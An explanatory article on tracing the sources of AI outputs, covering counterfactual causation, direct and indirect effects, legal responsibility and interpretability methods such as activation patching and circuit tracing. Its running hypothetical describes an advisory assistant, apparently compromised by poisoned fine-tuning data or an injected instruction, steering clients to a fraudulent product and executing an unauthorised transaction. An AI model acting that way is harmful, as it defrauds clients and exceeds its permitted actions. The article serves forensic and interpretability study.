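# Finding the source of an AI system's output: causal tracing, logging and degrees of responsibility

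## What counts as the source of an output

In machine learning, attribution means identifying what produced a system's output and how much each candidate contributed. It matters most after something has gone wrong, when a company has to decide what to repair and a regulator or court has to decide who answers for the damage. Investigators have three kinds of tools. They can change one part of the system and see whether the outcome changes, re-run a decision from sufficiently detailed logs, and, when they find several causes, use formulas to divide responsibility among them. What investigators can find with these tools depends on how they define a source.

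An invented incident, lightly adapted from *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), illustrates most of the difficulties. A financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant bought from another company to answer clients' questions and place transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant starts to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually executes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the firm's files, an instruction that an outsider hid in the assistant's input, a recent update to the model, or a badly set permission on the transaction tool. It is also possible that nobody attacked the system and that it produced the harmful output while working as built.

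### The parts of the assistant

The assistant is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model converts the text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Layer $l$ computes $a^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ from the previous layer's output, in the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). The values $a^{(l)}$, called activations, exist only while the model processes one input. Training sets the weights $\theta$, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws the next token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again.

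Developers set the weights in stages. They first train a base model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They often save copies, called checkpoints, during training. Someone who slips bad examples into the fine-tuning set changes the weights, and so does a developer who ships an update.

Clients never deal with the model alone. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC* that even people who think they are talking directly to ChatGPT reach it through a web interface, input checks and post-processing. In the financial assistant, the operator (the firm that configures and runs the system) writes a system prompt, which is text that precedes every conversation. A retrieval component searches the firm's documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model can also call tools, read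 the results and continue, which makes the assistant an agent whose output can be a trade as well as a sentence. The corrupted document, the injected instruction and the loose permission are all in this surrounding software and do not change the weights. Staeves and colleagues list the records that each stage of a system's life leaves behind. They deliberately leave the stages unordered, because an investigator who thinks the problem began at one stage may wrongly skip the others.

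### Making a difference

The usual starting point is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) opens with the 1973 theory of David Lewis, who thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference". In his theory, if $c$ and $e$ both happened, $e$ causally depends on $c$ if and only if $e$ would not have happened without $c$. The corrupted document is a source of the bad recommendation if the assistant would not have made the recommendation without it.

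Because language models sample their outputs at random, we need Lewis's definition of dependence for chancy events. Under this definition, $e$ depends on $c$ if the chance of $e$ would have been much lower without $c$. For example, an assistant might have named the fraudulent product in one conversation out of fifty without a particular document, but if the document raised that chance to one in two, it counts as a source.

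Working out what would have happened requires a model of how things depend on each other. A structural causal model is a set of variables, with equations that determine each one from other variables and chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how cooked the meat is equals the flame times 1 if there is meat on the grill, or 0 if not. With the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention replaces one equation and keeps the rest. Replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" makes the meat come out rare but leaves the gas level at 3, because an intervention affects only variables that depend on the one it sets.

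AI systems suit this treatment unusually well, since most of their equations are code that someone can run. An investigator can delete the corrupted document, keep everything else the same, and ask the assistant the same question a few hundred times. But an injured client is asking a slightly different question. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the difference with aspirin. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about an intervention, while "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question about one headache that has already gone.

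Random sampling makes it harder to tell how one word in a language model's output affected what followed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says its favourite colour is "blue" and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To see what it would have added after "purple", one can substitute that word and let the model continue. It might then thank the user for asking, but a new run from "blue" might do the same, because each new run uses fresh random draws. Isolating the effect of the word requires reusing the random numbers from the original run.

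Even that is not enough unless one knows how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues note in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) that two structural models can give the same results for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened in a given case. For example, suppose the assistant gives products A, B and C chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and names B. Without a certain document, the chances would have been 40, 55 and 5 per cent.

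- One sampler lays the products end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number falls. If the number was 0.35, it picked B (which ran from 0.30 to 0.70), but without the document it would have picked A (which would have run from 0 to 0.40).
- Another sampler, the Gumbel-max sampler, adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each chance and picks the largest total. It would have stayed with B, because B's chance grew by a larger factor than A's or C's.

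Both samplers produce exactly the same percentages over many runs, so no amount of re-running tells them apart.

Chatzi and colleagues get around this by building the Gumbel-max sampler into two open models and storing the state of the random number generator at each token, so that the counterfactual can be computed. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the random numbers from the text afterwards, which doesn't require a stored state but assumes that the model used a Gumbel-max sampler. An investigator who has no stored state and no reason to make that assumption can report how often the assistant misbehaves with and without the document, but should probably not claim more about a single conversation.

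### Total, direct and indirect effects

One cause can work through another. The assistant's model writes its own search queries, so poisoned fine-tuning could make it recommend the fraudulent product outright, and could also make it look up the corrupted document more often. Suppose that a cleanly trained model would retrieve the document in 20 per cent of conversations and the poisoned one retrieves it in 70 per cent, and that the chance of a fraudulent recommendation is as follows (all the numbers are invented):

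| Fine-tuning data | Document absent | Document retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0% | 10% |
| Poisoned | 20% | 80% |

The total effect of the poisoning is the whole change it causes. A clean model recommends the product in 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of conversations, and a poisoned one in 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62 per cent, so the total effect is 60 percentage points.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the two effects by combining parts of the clean and poisoned situations. The direct effect is the change in the rate when the model is poisoned but receives the documents that a clean model would have retrieved. The rate is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 per cent, which is 30 points above the clean rate of 2 per cent. The indirect effect is the change when the model is clean but receives the documents that the poisoned model would have retrieved. The rate is then 0.7 × 10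 = 7 per cent, a rise of 5 points.

These add up to 35 points, 25 short of the total of 60. The missing 25 appear only when the poisoned weights and the corrupted document are present together, which neither mixed situation captures. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear systems, where causes add, but need not in general. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland had earlier defined a "total indirect effect" that does sum with the direct effect to the total. On their definition, the indirect effect here is 60 − 30 = 30 points. So one expert could testify that retrieval carried a twelfth of the effect and another that it carried half, using the same data and making no arithmetical mistake.

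One can also fix retrieval instead of letting it vary naturally, which gives what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. Poisoning adds 20 points when the document is always absent and 70 when it is always present. The 20-point effect is the relevant one for deciding whether deleting the document would make the assistant safe. It would not, since the poisoned model still misbehaves in a fifth of conversations without the document.

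### When removing one cause changes nothing

The simple counterfactual test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two or more causes were each enough to produce the outcome, so removing one alone changes nothing. For example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If Suzy had not thrown, the window would still have broken, and the same is true for Billy. By the test, neither throw was a cause.

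In the financial assistant, the poisoned weights and an injected instruction might each have been enough to produce the unauthorised transaction. If so, an engineer who removes only the instruction will see the transaction go through again and wrongly rule the instruction out. Testing the weights the same way will lead to the same mistake. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds this weakness across methods that score parts of the input or individual training examples, where removing items one at a time overlooks the interactions between them.

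The obvious repair is to remove causes in groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a definition, based on the work of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, that counts Suzy's throw as a cause because it belongs to a smallest set of things (both throws) that would have to change for the window to survive. Under a related legal test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. According to the Encyclopedia, no definition yet matches intuition in every case, and Lewis thought that cases like the two rocks make poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Testing groups is also hard in practice, because the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each new suspect and reaches 31 with only five.

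### Sources that influence and sources that support

In everyday use, "source" can also mean something one cites. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two uses. A corroborative source supports what the output states. A contributive source is a piece of training data that influenced the model, as judged by comparison with the same model trained without it.

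One example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the model never processed the page, and it does so whichever model gave the answer. A training document contributed to the content if the model would have made a different claim without it. The document therefore contributed if the model would otherwise have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 metres", which is the same claim in different units.

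The same contrast applies to documents that the assistant retrieves. Suppose it recommends the fraudulent product and cites a brochure from the firm's files. The brochure supports the recommendation, but the recommendation may not have depended on it. A poisoned model could have recommended the product anyway and found the brochure afterwards.

### Causes and culprits

Knowing what caused an output is not enough to determine who is to blame for it. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses of "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means having been a cause, though not necessarily the only or most important one. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the firm's duty to set tool permissions properly. Legal liability means being open to punishment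 or a claim for compensation. Someone is morally responsible only if they acted voluntarily and could have foreseen the result, and they are to blame only if they also fell short of a standard they owed to others.

The assistant can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons and because such a system cannot choose to act otherwise. On their account, causal responsibility is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but never sufficient. Evidence that the transaction depended on the firm's permission setting therefore supports a negligence claim, but the client still has to show that the firm owed a duty of care and breached it.

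People often mix these senses when they judge causes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants about chains of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Participants rated the AI as more causal than the human when the human set the goal and the AI chose the means, but rated the human as more causal when the human set both. They also rated the developer as highly causal despite its distance from the outcome, and including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. Counterfactual dependence does not weaken in this way, because if the harm would not have happened without the user's instruction, that stays true however many developers were involved.

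### What an investigator can reach

Which of these questions an investigator can answer depends on their access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three levels, and in practice many investigators have a mix of them.

| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence in hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights, checkpoints, training data and settings, as well as deployment records |
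| Grey-box | A firm that deploys someone else's model | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, records of tool calls |
| Black-box | An outside regulator | Inputs, outputs and their timing |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical incident, the developer links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm finds with medium confidence that the corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the permission checks ran as configured. The regulator can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically but cannot tell a fault in the weights from a fault in the input. These outcomes are also invented, and nobody has yet tested the workflow across a body of real investigations, so the confidence levels are only illustrative.

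The firm's test can mislead if the developer has since replaced the poisoned model with a clean one. With the invented numbers above, the document would then produce a bad recommendation only 10 per cent of the time, and the firm might clear a document that had raised the rate from 20 to 80 per cent in the model its clients used. The firm can change documents, prompts and permissions, but it needs the weights to intervene inside the model, for instance by copying activations from one run into another (activation patching). To retrain the model without the suspect examples, it would need both the weights and the training data.

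The exact text that went into the model, including the system prompt and retrieved documents, is the evidence lost soonest, and the firm is best placed to save it. It usually disappears with the request unless the software stores it. Weights and training data last much longer, but the developer holds them, and the people who first notice the harm cannot access them. The regulator is in the weakest position. By the time it starts work, the developer has already updated the model, and the regulator has nothing linking the harmful outputs to the version that produced them.

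## Tracing an output through a model's internal activations

A developer who has a model's weights can stop the computation partway, overwrite some of the activations and let the rest of the model run. In activation patching, also called causal tracing, the new values come from a run of the same model on a different input. If the answer changes, it depended on the overwritten values.

The activations of a language model form a grid, with a column for each token of the input and a row for each layer. Each cell holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In each layer, attention heads add information from the columns of earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds a transformation of what is already in the column. The model computes its next token from the last cell of the last column. A researcher can patch a whole hidden state,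 the output of one head or MLP, or even a single neuron.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with two prompts about landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
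3. In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher replaces the activation with the stored one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the mixture.

If the patched run gives "Paris", the patched-in values contained enough information to identify the landmark. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other location of interest in the model and maps the results.

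Most patches shift the answer only partly, so researchers measure the shift with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let $LD$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The share of the answer that a patch restores is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it brings back the clean result in full. Here is an example with invented numbers:

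| Run | Logit difference | Share restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 4.0 | |
| Corrupted | −3.0 | |
| Patched: layer 10, last token of the landmark's name | 2.6 | 5.6 / 7 = 0.80 |
| Patched: layer 10, the word "is" | −2.9 | 0.1 / 7 = 0.01 |
| Patched: one attention head in layer 20 | −3.7 | −0.7 / 7 = −0.10 |

A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two words. In the corrupted run, "Rome" is therefore about 20 times as likely as "Paris", and after the first patch "Paris" is about 13 times as likely as "Rome". The head in layer 20 has a negative score because its clean output shifts the odds away from the right answer. A score can also exceed 1, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch can overshoot the clean run's logit difference.

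If the corrupted run already gives "Paris" a probability near zero, that probability can hardly fall further, so measuring the change in probability will miss a component that suppresses the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences for this reason. A patch can also break the model, so *Test, then Route* (2026), which traces how models follow rules stated in the prompt, counts an answer as flipped only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 30 per cent.

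### From gender bias to stored facts

The technique grew out of causal mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect effects. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt but set a neuron to the value it had taken for "man". The resulting change in the ratio was the indirect effect through that neuron.

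To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people, such as a nurse and a farmer. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, setting 10 of the 144 heads changed the result as much as setting all of them. The researchers found no such concentration in an untrained copy, which suggests that training produced it. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total, which surprised them because the network is non-linear.

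*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact. The study used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the answer "Seattle". The researchers created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name (the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network), rather than by using a second prompt. The noise had a spread three times that of the embeddings. It lowered the average probability of the correct word from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent.

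They then restored the hidden states one at a time and found that two regions had large effects. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from those states. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring only that token's state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

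In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so the information in them must have passed through the MLPs above. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name. They edited the weights of one such layer to insert new facts. Others have since disputed that the peak of a trace shows where a fact is stored.

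These are averages, and individual prompts could look different. For "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", for "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows", and for some facts no token of the name stood out. Someone investigating a disputed output would need to trace that specific output, since the average could point to the wrong token.

### Noise or a substituted prompt

Noise works on any prompt, but it is hard to say exactly what information it removes, whereas substituting another prompt removes only a chosen difference between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* how much the result depends on the substitute. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Comparing it with the same phrase in Italian finds the parts that handle the language, and comparing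 "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds the parts that select which fact to give. Each comparison misses parts that treat both prompts alike, however much they contribute to the answer. The two prompts also need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

The two kinds of corruption can produce different maps. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment with noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16. They found no salient peak with substituted prompts, and across their variations the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substituted prompts.

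Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as hiding the information, and they found some evidence for this in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads in the small GPT-2 copy the missing name, and on clean prompts they put 58 per cent of their attention on "Mary". Under noise they split it almost evenly between the names, at 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring the heads that direct these copying heads recovered the full logit difference after a substitution but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution wherever a suitable prompt exists, but they do not call the noise results illusory, since substitution gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

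### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also copy values in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer while everything else about the run is still wrong. If copying corrupted values into an otherwise clean run makes the answer disappear, the values they replaced were necessary.

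The difference is clearest with two components, A and B, that feed into the answer:

| How A and B combine | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are needed | No change | The answer is lost |
| Either is enough | The answer returns | No change |

The second row is another case of overdetermination, with components in place of Suzy and Billy, and it occurs in trained models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that do little until a researcher disables the head that normally performs a task, and then perform it themselves. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the disabled head appeared less than a third as important as it was.

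Restoring can also miss components that matter, because a hidden state late in the network already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" into the column for "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. A researcher who only restored values would therefore miss the head, while corrupting values in the clean run would reveal both the head and the neuron.

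Recent experiments tend to run patches in both directions and add controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patches three small models at the number that states the score penalty for seeking help and at the final token of the prompt. The study selects layers using 128 questions, then tests the patches on 512 new ones. It also compares each patch with a random disturbance of the same size and tests replacing an activation with itself. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two other controls: patching the same number of randomly chosen heads, and taking the replacement values from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. If a patch restores the answer no better than these controls do, the result is weak evidence that the component itself matters.

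### From components to circuits

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream that reads from the patched component. Path patching changes only one connection, so one chosen component receives the new value and all the others receive the old one. Suppose that head A affects the answer and that head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching doesn't distinguish these cases. Path patching does, because changing the direct connection from A to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

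Patching takes a lot of computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies it to models that control robots, notes that every measurement needs its own pass through the network. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes.

Attribution patching replaces all those passes with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the model as if it responded to small changes in a straight line. If $m$ is the measure of interest, such as the logit difference, and $a$ is an activation, the estimated effect of patching it is

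$$\left(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The first factor is how far the patch would move the activation, and the second is how steeply the measure responds. In a made-up example, an activation of two numbers has clean values (2.0, 1.0), corrupted values (0.5, 1.5) and slopes (1.2, −0.4). The estimate is 1.5 × 1.2 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 2.0 logits. One backward pass (the calculation that developers use in training to find how each weight affects the error) gives the slopes for every activation. The whole map then needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates the saving at roughly 30,000-fold in the GPT-2 XL example.

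The estimate is decent for small pieces such as the output of one head and poor for whole hidden states, where a patch changes too much at once for a straight-line approximation to be accurate. It can also miss components that matter, since a curve may be flat where its slope is measured and steep a little further on. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two classes of failure that produce such misses and modify the method to reduce them. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) compares estimates with real patches in three Qwen3 models (open models from Alibaba) and finds rank correlations of only 0.56 to 0.61. Nanda himself advises using the estimates to choose a shortlist of components and then running real patches on those.

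Researchers can use the same estimate to search for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. They pick a task, a set of prompt pairs and a measure, and write the model as a graph with components as nodes and connections as edges. A program then scores every edge and deletes the lowest-scoring ones, leaving the proposed circuit. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that scoring the edges by attribution patching beat the existing automated methods while using much less computation. This circuit is best treated as a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit, including that patching it restores the behaviour, that ablating it (removing or neutralising it) destroys the behaviour, and that both results hold on new examples.

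### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are awkward units for an explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built circuits from "features" instead. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a very large set of features, of which only about a hundred are active at any token. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as "in an acronym". Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model.

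The replacement is far from perfect. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version picked the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. (The test left out easy tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence.) To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong, and freeze the attention patterns as they were in the original run. The corrected replacement reproduces the original output exactly, and within it the features influence one another linearly. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

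$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. The incoming connections of a feature add up to its total input, so one can read off which earlier features drove it and by how much. With invented numbers, a feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 units, and if the total input is 2, it supplied three quarters.

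Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

In one example, the model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter and then to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" hardly appears in the graph. The researchers think it matters mainly by influencing which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph cannot show that influence because it treats attention as frozen, so it records what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

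A graph also describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original model through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by strengthening or weakening features in the original model and comparing the resulting changes with the graph's predictions. They report that the two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

Other groups soon adopted the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for open models. The company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, trained a transcoder that reached 59 per cent token accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to the image generator FLUX.1. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for the slow work of grouping and labelling features, but so far only for one model and a limited set of tasks.

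### Tracing in larger models and agents

The coding study is the closest of the 2026 experiments to the financial assistant, because it traces text in an agent's prompt to the agent's first action. The agents had to find the right place in a codebase. Their prompt contained a line giving the correct location in the clean run and an equally long line giving a wrong one in the corrupted run. The largest model had 32 billion weights, about 20 times as many as GPT-2 XL.

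In the first three quarters of the layers, patching the hidden states at the line closed 85 to 98 per cent of the gap between the two runs. In the last quarter, patching the final positions of the prompt closed 90 to 92 per cent. So the models stored the location at the line where it appeared, then moved it late in the computation to the end of the prompt, where they predict the next token.

The researchers then disabled the ten heads with the largest patching effects. In the 32-billion-weight model, this cut the share of first actions aimed at the correct location by 17 percentage points more than disabling random heads did. In a 4-billion-weight model, the same step changed the logits but not the action, so a shift in logits is not reliable evidence of a change in behaviour. The patching test failed its preset check on two of Google's Gemma models. Those models feed information about each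 token into every layer separately, so a patch to the hidden state leaves some of the corrupted input in place.

For the largest commercial models, most of the public evidence comes from the developers. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises the part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that deals with the model's internals. Anthropic found directions in the activations that represent emotions by comparing runs on stories whose characters feel them, then pushed the model's activations along those directions. Pushing towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and pushing towards negative ones made them less common. This shows that the directions can change what the model does, but showing that they produced a particular past action would require patching the activations in that run.

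### What a trace returns

Suppose the developer of the financial assistant's model wants to trace the fraudulent recommendation. It runs a client's question with the corrupted document in the prompt, runs it again with a legitimate product's name in the document instead, and patches activations from one run into the other. The developer might find that a few attention heads in the later layers copy the product's name from the document to the point where the model writes its recommendation, though this would establish the pathway only for this behaviour on this pair of prompts.

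The developer had to suspect the document before building the pair. If the assistant had retrieved forty documents, the developer could not have told from the heads which one to vary. If poisoned weights make the model name the fraudulent product whatever the document contains, both runs give the same answer and there is no difference for a patch to restore. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) adapts patching to trace how and where behaviours learned in fine-tuning arise, but locating a behaviour inside the network does not identify the training examples that produced it. The developer also cannot learn from the activations who placed the document in the firm's files, because the model computes the same values whoever uploaded it.

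## Whether internal traces identify the real cause

A patch can show that the overwritten activations can affect the answer. Developers usually want to conclude more, for example that the model stores the behaviour there, or that a part played no role if removing it changes nothing. Since 2023, researchers have found cases where such conclusions fail, and have tried to fix the methods.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

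Meng and colleagues used averaged traces to choose which layer of a model to edit. If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, replacing that fact should work best at the layer where its trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They individually traced 652 facts stored in the model, then tried to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers, using ROME, the editing method Meng and colleagues developed.

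The traces hardly predicted which edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible rise in the false answer's probability.

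The researchers then tried edits that more closely resembled tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, the same noisy input that tracing uses. Even then, the traces explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact, and that an edit can override that information at other layers. They do not conclude that the traces are wrong. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a large enough change at one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a trace found the right place. If the developer of the financial assistant's model changes the weights at a traced layer and the fraudulent recommendation disappears,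 the developer has found a repair, but the cause may lie elsewhere in the model.

### Copying weights instead of activations

An activation may affect the output merely by passing on something that an earlier part of the model computed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights between models to try to find where a behaviour is stored. They give the same input to a base model and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measure how much of the new behaviour appears.

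Suppose fine-tuning changed head A to detect an instruction, and head B, which it did not change, passes the result on. Copying B's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the behaviour, because that activation already contains A's result. Copying B's weights has no effect, because they are the same in both models. Only copying A's weights shows where the change is.

Following an instruction takes a whole response, so a single next token is a poor measure of it. Sun and colleagues use an internal measure instead. They average the difference between the fine-tuned model's hidden states with and without an instruction, which gives a direction, and let $F$ be how closely a model's hidden state matches that direction. The score of a component $c$ is the average over many inputs of

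$$\frac{F(\text{base model with } c\text{'s fine-tuned weights}) - F(\text{base model})}{F(\text{fine-tuned model}) - F(\text{base model})}$$

If the base model scores 0.10, the fine-tuned one 0.60 and the patched one 0.25 (invented numbers), the component's weights restore 0.15 / 0.50 = 30 per cent of the difference. There are too many neurons to test individually, so the researchers shortlist them with a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching. The likely sources were mostly in early layers. Heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into a response.

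The method locates only what differs between the two models. Weights they share score zero, even if the behaviour depends heavily on them, and a component that works only together with other changed weights may score near zero when copied alone. Still, the developer of the financial assistant's model could compare the poisoned model with a checkpoint from before the poisoning. That would work even if the poisoned model recommended the fraudulent product for every prompt, where activation patching between two prompts finds nothing.

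### When other parts compensate

Backup heads can hide the importance of a head that a researcher disables. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that whole attention layers can also compensate when another is disabled, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it might otherwise have explained why the models could compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common this is in ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found such self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes disabling a helpful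 head improved the prediction.

Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from rescaling and didn't involve any other head or neuron. Models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before they compute the logits. Removing a head that agrees with the others tends to shrink the state, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attention heads that compensate when others are disabled. It measures the effect of disabling each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already disabled, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. When GPT-2 small has to supply a missing name, disabling the three main copying heads lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight known backup heads offset most of the loss, as their combined contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

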